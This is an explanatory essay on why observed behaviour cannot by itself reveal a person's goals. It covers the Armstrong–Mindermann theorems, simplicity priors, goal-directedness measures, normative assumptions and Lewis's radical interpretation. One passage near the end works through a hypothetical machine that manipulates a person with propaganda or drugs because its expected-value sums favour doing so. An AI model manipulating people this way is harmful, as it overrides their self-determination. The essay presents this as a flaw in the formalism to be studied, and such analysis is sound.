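The term P(π | R, p) is 1 if planner p turns R into π and 0 otherwise. The likelihood is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into Ana's behaviour, and it is undefined without P(p).

Suppose two observers consider only the cake reward and the wellbeing reward, think the two equally likely, and allow only the far-sighted and short-sighted planners. With the cake reward, Ana chooses cake under either planner, so the likelihood of her behaviour is 1. With the wellbeing reward, she chooses cake only under the short-sighted planner, so the likelihood is the probability that she is short-sighted. An observer who puts that probability at 10 per cent concludes that Ana has the cake reward with probability 1/1.1, or 91 per cent. An observer who puts it at 90 per cent concludes that the probability is 1/1.9, or 53 per cent. More observation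 will not reduce their disagreement, because both already know her whole policy.

Gorman and Armstrong express the same gap as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The pair (R, p) determines the policy π, but the policy doesn't contain all the information needed to specify the pair. They compare the missing information to the labels people attach to training data, and argue that it must come from normative assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake.

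### Is this Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"?

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that facts about what is the case never by themselves imply what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of this problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) defends the same reading. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing an ethical commitment or a whim, or may have misunderstood the options. Spizzirri argues that no amount of behavioural data could show which of these is true, because what someone chose and what ought to be chosen are logically distinct.

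These examples seem better described as a problem of underdetermination, in which many values fit the same behaviour and an observer needs prior information about the person to choose among them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the difficulty this way. Whether Ana misunderstood her options is a question about her psychology that we could answer without any view of what she ought to do. Economists similarly describe an identification problem, which for Rawat and Rust covers a person's discount factor and beliefs as well as their reward. Behaviour fails to reveal beliefs about the world in much the same way as it fails to reveal values.

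*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the distinction between facts and values to another question: whose behaviour should a machine learn from, and should it leave out people who are clearly unethical? That question would remain even if we knew everyone's preferences exactly.

If Ana's preferences are a fact about her, evidence other than her choices might reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he will win. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. The procedure she follows could show which goal she has, because to win she would estimate her chances from the cards and call if they were good, while to lose she would estimate them from Bob's manner and call if they were bad.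 But we would need to know what each part of the procedure refers to, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

In a blog post about the theorem, Armstrong doubts that an agent's inner workings must settle what it wants. He describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the next flip, and so on. The agent may want to press the first button and the switch overrides it, or it may want to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch may change what it wants. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* concludes that a preference is an interpretation we place on an agent and "not a fact about the world". According to the essay, an AI that could predict people perfectly might still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

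The button agent only weakly supports such a general conclusion, because nothing in its program represents an aim, whereas people can at least think about what they want. A narrower version of the point is harder to dismiss. Even if the friend learned everything about Ana's psychology, including her craving at eight o'clock, her regret at midnight and her sincere promise at breakfast, the friend would still have to decide whether the craving is part of what Ana wants or an obstacle to it. Calling the craving a mistake means judging it by some standard, and Hume's comparison applies to the choice of that standard. The theorem itself is a result about underdetermination and concerns only what behaviour can establish.

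### What a trivial theorem rules out

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof "trivial" and the result unsurprising, since they assume nothing about the planner. Everitt and colleagues concede the same about their theorem. A critic could fairly add that nobody believes in a planner that fails for exactly one reward.

The theorem does, however, imply that a machine learning system cannot discover people's goals and biases together from recordings of their behaviour alone, no matter how much data or computing power it has. If such a system settles on one reward, part of the answer came from its designers, perhaps without their noticing. Gorman and Armstrong point out that programmers can build in such assumptions when they correct "obvious errors" in the data.

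One reader of Armstrong's post objected that the assumptions are easy to find. That morning the reader had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed enough to reject the theory that people want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong replied that any particular theory is easy to reject, but a great many others remain. The example also assumes we already know that the reader did not want to be stabbed. The theorem leaves open how much of this knowledge an observer needs, and Armstrong at first thought a preference for simple explanations might be enough.

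## Does preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

Some of the planners that fit Ana's behaviour look contrived, such as one that is rational for every reward function except hers. The usual way to deal with them is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that Occam's razor is not enough to recover a person's preferences. They prove part of this claim and argue informally for the rest.

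### Why simplicity usually helps

Their first theorem is one of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which state that no learning method works better than any other if nothing is assumed about the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. A learner sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the labels of the others. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels it has seen give no information about the rest, so no method beats chance on average. For example, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

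Scientists avoid this conclusion by giving more weight to simple hypotheses. Simplicity can be defined exactly using the *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern and the program has to contain the whole record.

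A simplicity prior then gives each hypothesis h a starting probability in proportion to

2^(−K(h))

Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a hypothesis 10 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1,024 to 1 against. After a hundred evenings of cake, "Ana always eats cake" and "Ana eats cake for a hundred evenings and then switches to fruit" fit the observations equally well. The second needs a longer program, since it has to store the number and the other food, so the prior makes cake more likely than fruit tomorrow.

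In practice this preference works well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most compressed to a much smaller size than random labels. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas, and even untrained language models with random weights did the same. Networks designed for images could learn from tables of airline delays. Louis, a physicist at Oxford, points out that such networks could fit almost any function to their data, so they must have a built-in bias that selects among the functions that fit.

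This success depends on the world being orderly. Lattimore and Hutter prove only that some method beats chance under a simplicity prior, and they call the result "extremely weak". Being able to check predictions also helps, because a learner that expects a green sky will soon be corrected. But an observer who predicts Ana's behaviour perfectly while being wrong about what she wants never gets such a correction.

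### Three explanations built from the behaviour itself

Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a decomposition as the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. They build three decompositions from the policy π alone.

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of Ana | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit | Anything at all |
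| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does | Keep her doing it |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants | Stop her, whatever she is doing |

The greedy planner is the short-sighted planner from Ana's kitchen, and there R_π happens to be the cake reward, so the second row looks like a sensible theory. It is much less sensible when applied to her whole life, because R_π then gives 1 point for every typing error and every missed train, since she did those things too. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three decompositions *degenerate*, because they fit any behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

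They are also short. Suppose we have a program that outputs some planner and reward that fit Ana's behaviour. A few more lines turn it into a program for any of the degenerate pairs:

1. Run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy π.
2. For the first pair, turn π into a planner that ignores its input, and attach the zero reward.
3. For the second pair, turn π into the reward R_π, and attach the greedy planner.
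4. For the third pair, build the second and reverse both its planner and its reward.

These steps use six basic operations, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any sensible programming language can express each briefly. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and stores the best action so far.

The exact result uses a number of bits, c, that is small enough to ignore. A language is *c-reasonable* if converting a pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or reversing both its planner and its reward, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits.

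Their Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. To prove it, let (p, R) be that simplest pair, whatever it is. Converting it into the indifferent planner p_π with zero reward adds at most c bits, so

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same reasoning covers the other two.

Proposition 8 concerns reversals. The reverse of a planner p, written −p, does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. If −p is given the reward −R, the two minus signs cancel:

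−p(−R) = p(R) = π

So whenever (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too, and by Proposition 8 their complexities differ by at most c. This applies to the true pair too. Suppose Ana really has the wellbeing reward and gives in each evening to whatever tastes better. In the reversed account, she dislikes the taste of cake, enjoys being sluggish, and picks the food with the lower reward each night. A helper who believed this would try to keep her sluggish.

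### How much room "comparable" leaves

Both propositions treat a difference of c bits as negligible, but under the simplicity prior even a few bits matter. A gap of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, and 100 bits means about 10³⁰ to 1. The invented numbers below show two ways the complexities could turn out for Ana's whole life, both consistent with the propositions if c is 100.

| Decomposition | Bits in case A | Bits in case B |
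|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 1,000,010 | 1,000,015 |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 1,000,030 | 1,000,030 |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | 1,000,040 | 1,000,040 |
| The pair people would endorse | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The endorsed pair reversed | 1,050,010 | 1,000,010 |

In case A, Occam's razor fails completely, because the endorsed pair is almost 50,000 bits longer than its degenerate rivals. In case B it works, favouring the endorsed pair over its reversal by 1,024 to 1 and over the indifferent planner by 32,768 to 1. We cannot tell from the propositions which case we are in.

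The odds in case B assume that reversing a pair adds 10 bits, but nothing guarantees that it adds even one. If the original program picks the action with the highest score, the reversed program can pick the lowest and change the signs of the scores. Neither change need make the program longer. Proposition 8 allows the original and reversed pairs to be equally simple, in which case an observer relying on simplicity has only an even chance of helping Ana rather than harming her.

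The number of competing pairs also matters. If 1,024 other pairs were each 10 bits longer than the endorsed pair, their combined probability would equal that of the endorsed pair. Ruling out the three degenerate pairs by name would take very little information, but slightly altered versions of them would remain.

### What the choice of language decides

A program's length depends on the programming language. Between any two general-purpose languages, an object's complexity differs by at most a constant, because a translator allows programs written in one language to run in the other. The constant is the same for every object, so Lattimore and Hutter consider it standard to pick a reference language arbitrarily.

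But the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 encodes the endorsed pair and every other pair needs an enormously long program. Occam's razor would then pick the endorsed pair. Their definition of a c-reasonable language excludes this trick, but they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn about one another, similarly concedes that its simplicity prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of reference machine and encoding.

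In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulates. Suppose a language puts the true theory of the weather at a disadvantage of 100 bits. The true theory recovers one bit each day it gives the actual weather twice the probability that its rival does, so after 100 such days the two are level. But the competing accounts of Ana give her actual behaviour the same probability every day. No observation can therefore change their relative probability, as Armstrong explains in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, and a disadvantage of 100 bits is permanent.

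This weakens both sides of the argument. The endorsed pair's 10-bit lead in case B could disappear in another language that looks just as natural. We could shorten the endorsed pair by choosing a language with short words for "goal" and "mistake". But then the observer would be getting our view of what counts as a mistake from the language instead of learning it from Ana.

### Counting time as well as length

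The greedy pair is short but inefficient. For every available action, the planner has to run Ana's policy again to check whether it chooses that action, because R_π scores actions on that basis. A measure of simplicity that penalised slow programs might therefore exclude the pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann examine two complexity measures in an appendix. Both add up the lengths of the planner and reward programs. One also adds the running time, and the other adds its logarithm. Neither helps exclude the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward and takes about as long to run as the policy.

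The other two degenerate pairs survive if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The greedy planner's program first checks whether the reward program has the form "1 if π chooses this action, otherwise 0". If it does, the planner runs π once and takes the action π chooses, which adds hardly any time. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

They also consider limiting the complexity of just one component. Penalising only the reward favours the zero reward, because it is the simplest possible, and penalising only the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But another pair could meet this requirement by combining the indifferent planner and zero reward in some states with the greedy planner and R_π in the others, with the states divided to make the two components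 about equally complex. Ana would then want nothing on her rested evenings, and on her sluggish evenings she would want to do exactly what she does. Nobody would accept this account of her goals, but it may be no more complex than the one people would endorse.

### Is the endorsed explanation really longer?

Whether Occam's razor fails depends on whether people resemble case A or case B. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that people resemble case A, so any reasonable decomposition of a human policy is much more complex than the simplest one. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They do not define this formally, since a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, so their case for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

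They argue first that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. A full description of anchoring would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in a particular person. A reasonable decomposition contains all of this, because it implies how much Ana loses by her choices in every possible state. The degenerate pairs imply something much simpler, either that she never loses anything or that she loses the same amount at every step.

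We may underestimate this complexity because judging other people feels easy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this judgment to social skills, which most people use without effort but which are very hard to program.

They also argue that what counts as a reasonable decomposition depends on who is judging. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. So a decomposition of Ana's behaviour would contain information about the culture and history of whoever produced it, as well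 as about her.

Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long studied rationality without finding a simple rule that separates goals from mistakes.

These arguments show fairly convincingly that a reasonable decomposition is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the degenerate pairs. Ana's behaviour is also complicated, and every degenerate pair has to contain a description of it. Suppose the shortest way to describe her behaviour is to describe her real goals and her real way of pursuing them, then apply the second to the first. The indifferent planner would then contain this entire description plus a little extra, so it would be slightly longer than the pair people endorse. This is case B, and it can hold however complex human biases are.

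The information about Ana's losses does not settle the matter either, because a program can give more information without being longer. A short program that simulates the planets can give their positions on every recorded night and also calculate where they would have been if the sun were heavier. A table of the recorded positions contains less information but is much longer.

A stronger version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning starts from the fact that a program for the endorsed pair must provide both Ana's behaviour and her losses. The endorsed pair is therefore more complex than the behaviour alone, unless some short rule derives the losses from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule. But if case B is true, one exists, namely to find the shortest program for her behaviour and read off the goals in it. No algorithm can carry out that search in general, because Kolmogorov complexity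 is not computable. Our failure to find a rule is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

#### A comparison with physics

The same reasoning seems to apply to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. We could instead suppose that the universe began empty and its only law is a list of everything that happens. Or the whole history could be the initial condition, with laws that do nothing. Both theories are only slightly longer than the correct one, because the correct theory provides a short way to generate the history. Yet few people would conclude that Occam's razor cannot help us find the laws of physics.

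*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies with the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but that does not matter in practice because both make the same predictions. The choice between two accounts of Ana that predict the same behaviour does matter, because a machine that maximised the reward from one account would treat her very differently from a machine that maximised the reward from the other.

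This reply is good but incomplete, since physicists want more than predictions of what will happen. An engineer can't use a law that merely lists events to work out what would have happened if a dam had failed. More importantly, physicists can set up new starting conditions and watch the same laws act on them, but nobody can give Ana a different reward function and watch the same planner act on it.

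#### What people are made of

People do use simplicity in some everyday judgements about motives. Suppose a man says that he cares about the poor, but he gives little, and only when others are watching. We could say that he does care and add a separate excuse for each lapse, but it is simpler to say that he wants to look generous. This is some evidence that we can use Occam's razor to distinguish between goals. However, both explanations assume that he is reasonably good at getting what he wants. We are therefore using simplicity to choose between rewards with the planner nearly fixed, which is much easier than choosing both.

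Which case is true of people depends largely on how their brains produce behaviour. If goals play a central part, a short description of Ana's behaviour might well include them. But the forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* contrasts a person who pursues a purpose with one who carries out a collection of evolved adaptations, and suggests that there may be no utility function that describes human decisions much more briefly than a list of those adaptations would.

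If this is right, the shortest program for Ana's behaviour would describe cravings, habits and moods, but no part of it would clearly be her reward function. Someone would still have to specify which of these count as goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises the same possibility, since it holds that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. This argument seems a better reason to believe Conjecture 9 than those in the original paper, but it rests on an uncertain claim about human psychology.

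### Looking for goals that compress behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann and argues that behaviour can reveal goals, at least for sufficiently capable agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes using simplicity to test whether a short goal can account for a long policy, rather than to find the shortest planner and reward together.

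Xu and Rivera (2024) write out her measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. For a policy π, it is

g(π) = max over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

Here u is a utility function, which scores whole courses of events, and M is a machine that fixes the agent's prior beliefs. The minimum is taken over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by u and M. The first term is the number of bits needed to specify a policy that does as well as the agent's, and the second is the number needed to state the agent's goal and beliefs. The score is high when the goal and beliefs take few bits to state but matching the agent's performance takes many.

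The degenerate explanations score close to zero on this measure:

- With R_π as the goal, only a policy that copies π does as well as π, so the first term is about K(π). But stating R_π also takes about K(π) bits, and the two cancel.
- With the zero reward, every policy does equally well, including one that takes only a few bits to describe.
- With −R_π, Ana does as badly as possible, so again every policy does at least as well as hers.

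The last of these results depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't systematically defeat itself, because Kosoy's measure looks only for goals that the agent achieves well. Other measures don't make this assumption. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adapt a method from IRL to build a measure on which a policy that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it. Kosoy's assumption is mild, but it restricts the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs this kind of restriction.

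Another problem with Kosoy's measure is that it ignores running time, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a chess program's policy needs 1,000,000 bits, and the rules and aim of chess need 5,000 (both numbers are invented). If no shorter policy played as well, the score would be 995,000. But a program that searches every possible game would play perfectly, and might need only 500 bits more than the rules and aim. The score would then be 500, even though that program would never finish a move in practice. Kosoy expects that the measure will have to be modified, for example by using priors that take limited computing resources into account.

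Xu and Rivera tried a version that a computer can calculate. They replaced simple goals with *sparse* ones, which give reward for only a few of the possible steps, to exclude convoluted rewards such as R_π. They then trained classifiers to recognise policies that were nearly optimal for sparse rewards. The classifiers could often distinguish such policies from others. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in policies for a taxi-driving game, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers gave the policies about the same scores as before. The method also estimates only how goal-directed a policy is, not what its goal is.

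Identifying the goal is the harder problem. Kosoy hopes that as an agent's score rises without limit, its behaviour will determine its utility function almost uniquely. She conjectured a precise version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, which combines a simplicity prior with perfect planning. She has since marked the original conjecture as false, though other versions may be true.

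Even a successful proof would leave a difficulty for anyone who wants to help people like Ana. Kosoy points out that a helper can presumably infer the goal exactly only in the limit where the agent already acts optimally, and there the helper cannot improve on the agent's choices. Below that limit there is room for improvement, but errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the helper's gains. She suggests giving the helper an advantage the person lacks, such as a faster computer, so that it could pursue the same goal more effectively.

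## What assumptions beyond behaviour would make inference possible?

People separate goals from mistakes every day, which is odd if behaviour and simplicity are not enough to do it. Most people who heard about Ana's promises and her cake would say that she gives in to temptation, not that she hates cake and keeps failing to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this puzzle at the end of their paper. Their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which favour one pair of planner and reward over another even though both produce the same policy.

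"Observation" here means recording what people do and say without assuming that what they say is true. Children hear adults say that somebody "gave in" or "didn't mean it", and can learn from examples when these phrases apply. In an online discussion of the problem, one commenter compared this to working beside a woman who hits a machine several times a day and says it is "flooping". Her colleague gradually notices that a flooping machine usually has a loose belt or makes a certain noise. But the colleague learns the word only by trusting what she says about the machine, and a child who trusts what adults say about motives is making a normative assumption too.

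In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He returns to Alice, the poker player who may want to win Bob's money or to flatter him by losing. Her friends could probably tell which by watching how she responds when Bob flirts or what she does after glimpsing his cards. The theorem also allows for an Alice who wants Bob but acts, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants money. We ignore this possibility because she does not fit our idea of a human being. Armstrong suggests finding out which assumptions of this kind people already make and giving them to a machine, rather than deriving them from first principles.

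### Taking people at their word

One obvious assumption is that people's sincere statements show what they want. Ana says at breakfast that she will eat fruit, and at midnight she says she should not have had the cake. If her friend assumes that such regret (the feeling, not the loss of value defined earlier) reveals her goals, the friend will favour the wellbeing reward over the cake reward.

Armstrong uses a small example to show how much this assumption achieves. Someone receives either a sword or a phone at random. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. Suppose she is either perfectly rational or perfectly self-defeating. Without further assumptions, she could prefer either present, because she might like saying those words on those occasions. If we assume that she describes her feelings accurately, she prefers the sword. She could still be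 self-defeating, though, if she wants the sword and wants to hide this but always fails when she tries to lie.

Suppose she acts to improve her chances of getting the sword, and keeps doing so in variations of the experiment. The self-defeating account then works only if her planner pursues swords competently and goes wrong only in what she says about them. This is more complicated than supposing that she is rational throughout. Occam's razor can therefore help us choose between a person and her reversal once we have decided to believe what she says, though it could not before.

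The difficulty is knowing when to believe people. Someone thanking a beloved relative for a present may not mean it, and a full list of such exceptions would be about as complicated as the biases it was meant to identify. We could train a system to recognise insincere statements from labelled examples, but *Normative assumptions*, another of Armstrong's posts, points out that the labels are themselves human statements. If we doubt someone who says "I am not racist", we have similar reasons to doubt her claim that she was telling the truth.

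Asking people to compare options does not avoid the problem either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers a reward from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers must assume a model of how people form these judgements, and that a poor model can produce a poor reward. The researchers studied whether designers could influence people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes. If they can, the answers would be easier to interpret, but we still would not know whether the model had described those people's goals correctly.

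Ana also contradicts herself. At eight o'clock she says, just as sincerely, that she wants cake, so her friend has to decide which statement to believe.

### Deciding which choices count

One approach gives more weight to choices people make calmly and with full information. Suppose Ana orders fruit at breakfast for her evening meal, but eats cake when evening comes. If the calmer choice counts for more, we infer that she wants fruit and that the cake is a lapse.

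Economists have developed careful versions of this idea under the name *behavioural welfare economics*. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), keep Samuelson's reliance on choices but do not require them to be consistent. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, such as the time of day or the wording of a question, which may affect a choice without changing what is on offer. The observer first decides which choice situations are relevant to welfare. One option is then unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second in a relevant situation that offers both.

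In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (2012), Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant assume instead that a person has one underlying ranking and that a mental process distorts it. The observer specifies this process and keeps every underlying ranking that the process could have turned into the rankings the person displays.

To compare the two methods, suppose the menu also includes fruit tart. From best to worst, Ana ranks the foods fruit–tart–cake at breakfast and tart–cake–fruit in the evening. For Rubinstein and Salant's method, suppose also that each of these rankings differs from her real one by at most one swap of neighbouring foods. Given the breakfast ranking, her real one could be fruit–tart–cake, tart–fruit–cake or fruit–cake–tart. Given the evening ranking, it could be tart–cake–fruit, cake–tart–fruit or tart–fruit–cake. Only tart–fruit–cake is on both lists.

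| Method and assumption | What Ana prefers |
|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel, both times count | Tart to cake, with no verdict on fruit |
| Bernheim and Rangel, only breakfast counts | Fruit, then tart, then cake |
| Bernheim and Rangel, only evenings count | Tart, then cake, then fruit |
| Rubinstein and Salant, at most one swap each time | Tart, then fruit, then cake |

Bernheim and Rangel's method is cautious when every choice counts, but the friend then can't infer whether Ana prefers fruit or cake. Rubinstein and Salant's method gives a complete ranking that Ana never displayed, and which depends entirely on the assumed distortion. If the friend assumed that Ana's ranking was distorted only in the evening, fruit would come first.

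The main objection to both methods is that choosing which decisions count, or which process distorts them, is itself a value judgement. This matters least when someone has misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road, although the cars come from the right. Nobody thinks these visitors want to be run over, and we can explain their mistake without any view about how they should live. But Ana knows what cake does to her. If her friend ignores her evening choices, the friend is deciding that plans matter more than cravings. Someone who favours the evening choices could reply that Ana makes her plan at breakfast but doesn't have to go without cake until the evening.

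Our ordinary notion of bias depends on similar judgements. Nobody minds if a person prefers cereal to curry in the morning and curry to cereal at lunch, because we think the time of day is a good reason to switch. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers three situations in which something raises or lowers the price that a shopper will pay:

- In a quiet classroom, the shopper has just heard an irrelevant high or low number.
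- The seller has just complimented or insulted the shopper.
- The seller has done so, and the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

He would call the first response a bias, the second something in between, and the last perfectly rational. In each case the price changes with something other than the goods, and our judgement depends on whether we think that other thing matters. One reader added that a person who greatly enjoyed having random numbers influence her could sensibly pay for the pleasure. We call anchoring a mistake because we do not believe that people care about such things.

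#### When the observer can change the circumstances

These judgements matter more if the observer can also influence the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override a person's behaviour, for example with propaganda or drugs, and make her pursue a new reward that it has chosen. Everything she does then fits two accounts. An observer who assumes that she remains rational will conclude that she now wants the new things and is getting them, while one who discounts manipulated behaviour will conclude that the machine has stopped her from pursuing what she wants.

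Even a machine that strongly favours the second account may decide to manipulate her. Suppose that it gives the first account a probability of only 5 per cent, and that leaving her alone is worth 5 points on either account. If it makes her crave something very easy to obtain, the result is worth 10 points on the first account and 4.9 on the second. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected value of manipulating her is

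0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.9 = 5.155

which is more than 5. The machine therefore does better, by its own calculation, if it manipulates her. Getting her reward right would not remove the incentive, because a machine can also increase an irrational person's reward by taking control of her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism has no term for self-determination.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

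Another possible assumption is that people usually get what they want in familiar settings. The friend could learn Ana's tastes from easy, everyday choices and then use those tastes to interpret her harder ones. This assumption rules out the reversed accounts, in which she wants the opposite of everything she pursues.

Psychologists rely on a similar assumption when they test whether an animal has a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as mental states that guide behaviour according to a principle of rationality, and gives the example of *reward devaluation*. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat has had little training and stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it was pursuing the water. If it keeps going there, it may be following a habit. Ana's friend could try the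 same test with tasteless cake. But the test identifies a goal only if we assume that an animal with a goal pursues it sensibly, since a planner that ignored rewards could also produce a policy of going elsewhere when the water moves.

If people are roughly rational in familiar settings, an observer should conclude that Ana wants cake, because she has made the same choice in her own kitchen hundreds of times. Her regret suggests the opposite. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the more general assumption that people even approximately maximise expected utility, and favours accounts that allow for limited mental resources. An observer could also assume a particular bias, such as impatience, but would then need to know that Ana has it.

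### Charity and radical interpretation

Philosophers worked on a wider version of this problem decades before machines could learn rewards. They asked how anyone could interpret a stranger whose beliefs, desires and language are all unknown. The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the *principle of charity* central to his answer. On this principle, an interpreter should look for a theory on which the stranger is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as judged by the interpreter.

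Without a principle like this, the stranger's words could mean almost anything if we gave him strange enough beliefs. Charity also limits the desires we can attribute to someone. It rules out the account on which Ana wants to do everything she does, because no interpreter thinks it good to make typing errors or miss trains. It helps less with cake, because an interpreter who values health will find the wellbeing reward more charitable, while one who lives for food may prefer the cake reward. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make this criticism more generally in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, where they argue that three interpreters with different desires and beliefs would charitably interpret the same person in three different ways.

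#### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the problem its most exact form. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. The question was about what makes an interpretation correct, not about how to discover one in practice. He proposed six constraints, of which three bear most directly on goals:

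- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his actions should have the highest expected utility by those beliefs and desires.
- *Charity.* Karl should believe and want what we would in his place. Lewis allows for differences in evidence and upbringing, so Karl need not share our taste in food, but his desires should come from roughly the same basic values as ours.
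- *Truthfulness.* Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his speech as part of a general practice of speaking truthfully.

The other three constrain how Karl's language works and how his words correspond to ours. Lewis took all six from common sense. He thought they partly define belief and desire, so a state that did not roughly fit them would not be a desire. Armstrong similarly treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward.

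Together, the constraints exclude the degenerate accounts of Ana. If she wants nothing and acts from habit, she has no reasons for what she does, which violates Rationalization. The reversed account also violates Rationalization. If she wants exactly what she does, her reasons are perfect but her desires violate Charity. The cake and wellbeing rewards are harder to separate, because Rationalization supports the first, while her promise and regret, if we take them as truthful, support the second.

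Lewis expected cases like this. When no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and he accepted that the person's desires are then indeterminate. One of his examples was the "confused desires of a compulsive thief", who seems similar to Ana. He did not accept that two interpretations could both fit the constraints perfectly. He wrote that a proof otherwise would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave no argument that the missing constraints exist.

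In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis added that we should interpret people as members of a kind. A faulty pocket calculator can store a number in its memory that it can't use properly, because the same internal state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Ana may want to be rested even if this desire never affects her supper, provided the same internal state leads most people to look after themselves. Comparing Ana with other people helps to exclude a planner peculiar to her, but we still need Rationalization to exclude reversing everyone's goals and planners at once.

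#### What remains undetermined

Even assuming perfect rationality would not be enough to determine a person's beliefs and desires from their behaviour. In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci describe two possible versions of Karl who have seen the same few green emeralds in a quarry. One believes the next emerald will be green and the other thinks it might be blue, and in the example the evidence permits either attitude. Both like green and blue emeralds and go looking for the next one, the first to find a green one and the second partly for the chance of a blue one. They argue that the two could have the same evidence and the same dispositions to act, and still differ in what they believe. Practical rationality rules out only some combinations of belief and desire, much as Ana's behaviour rules out only some combinations of planner and reward.

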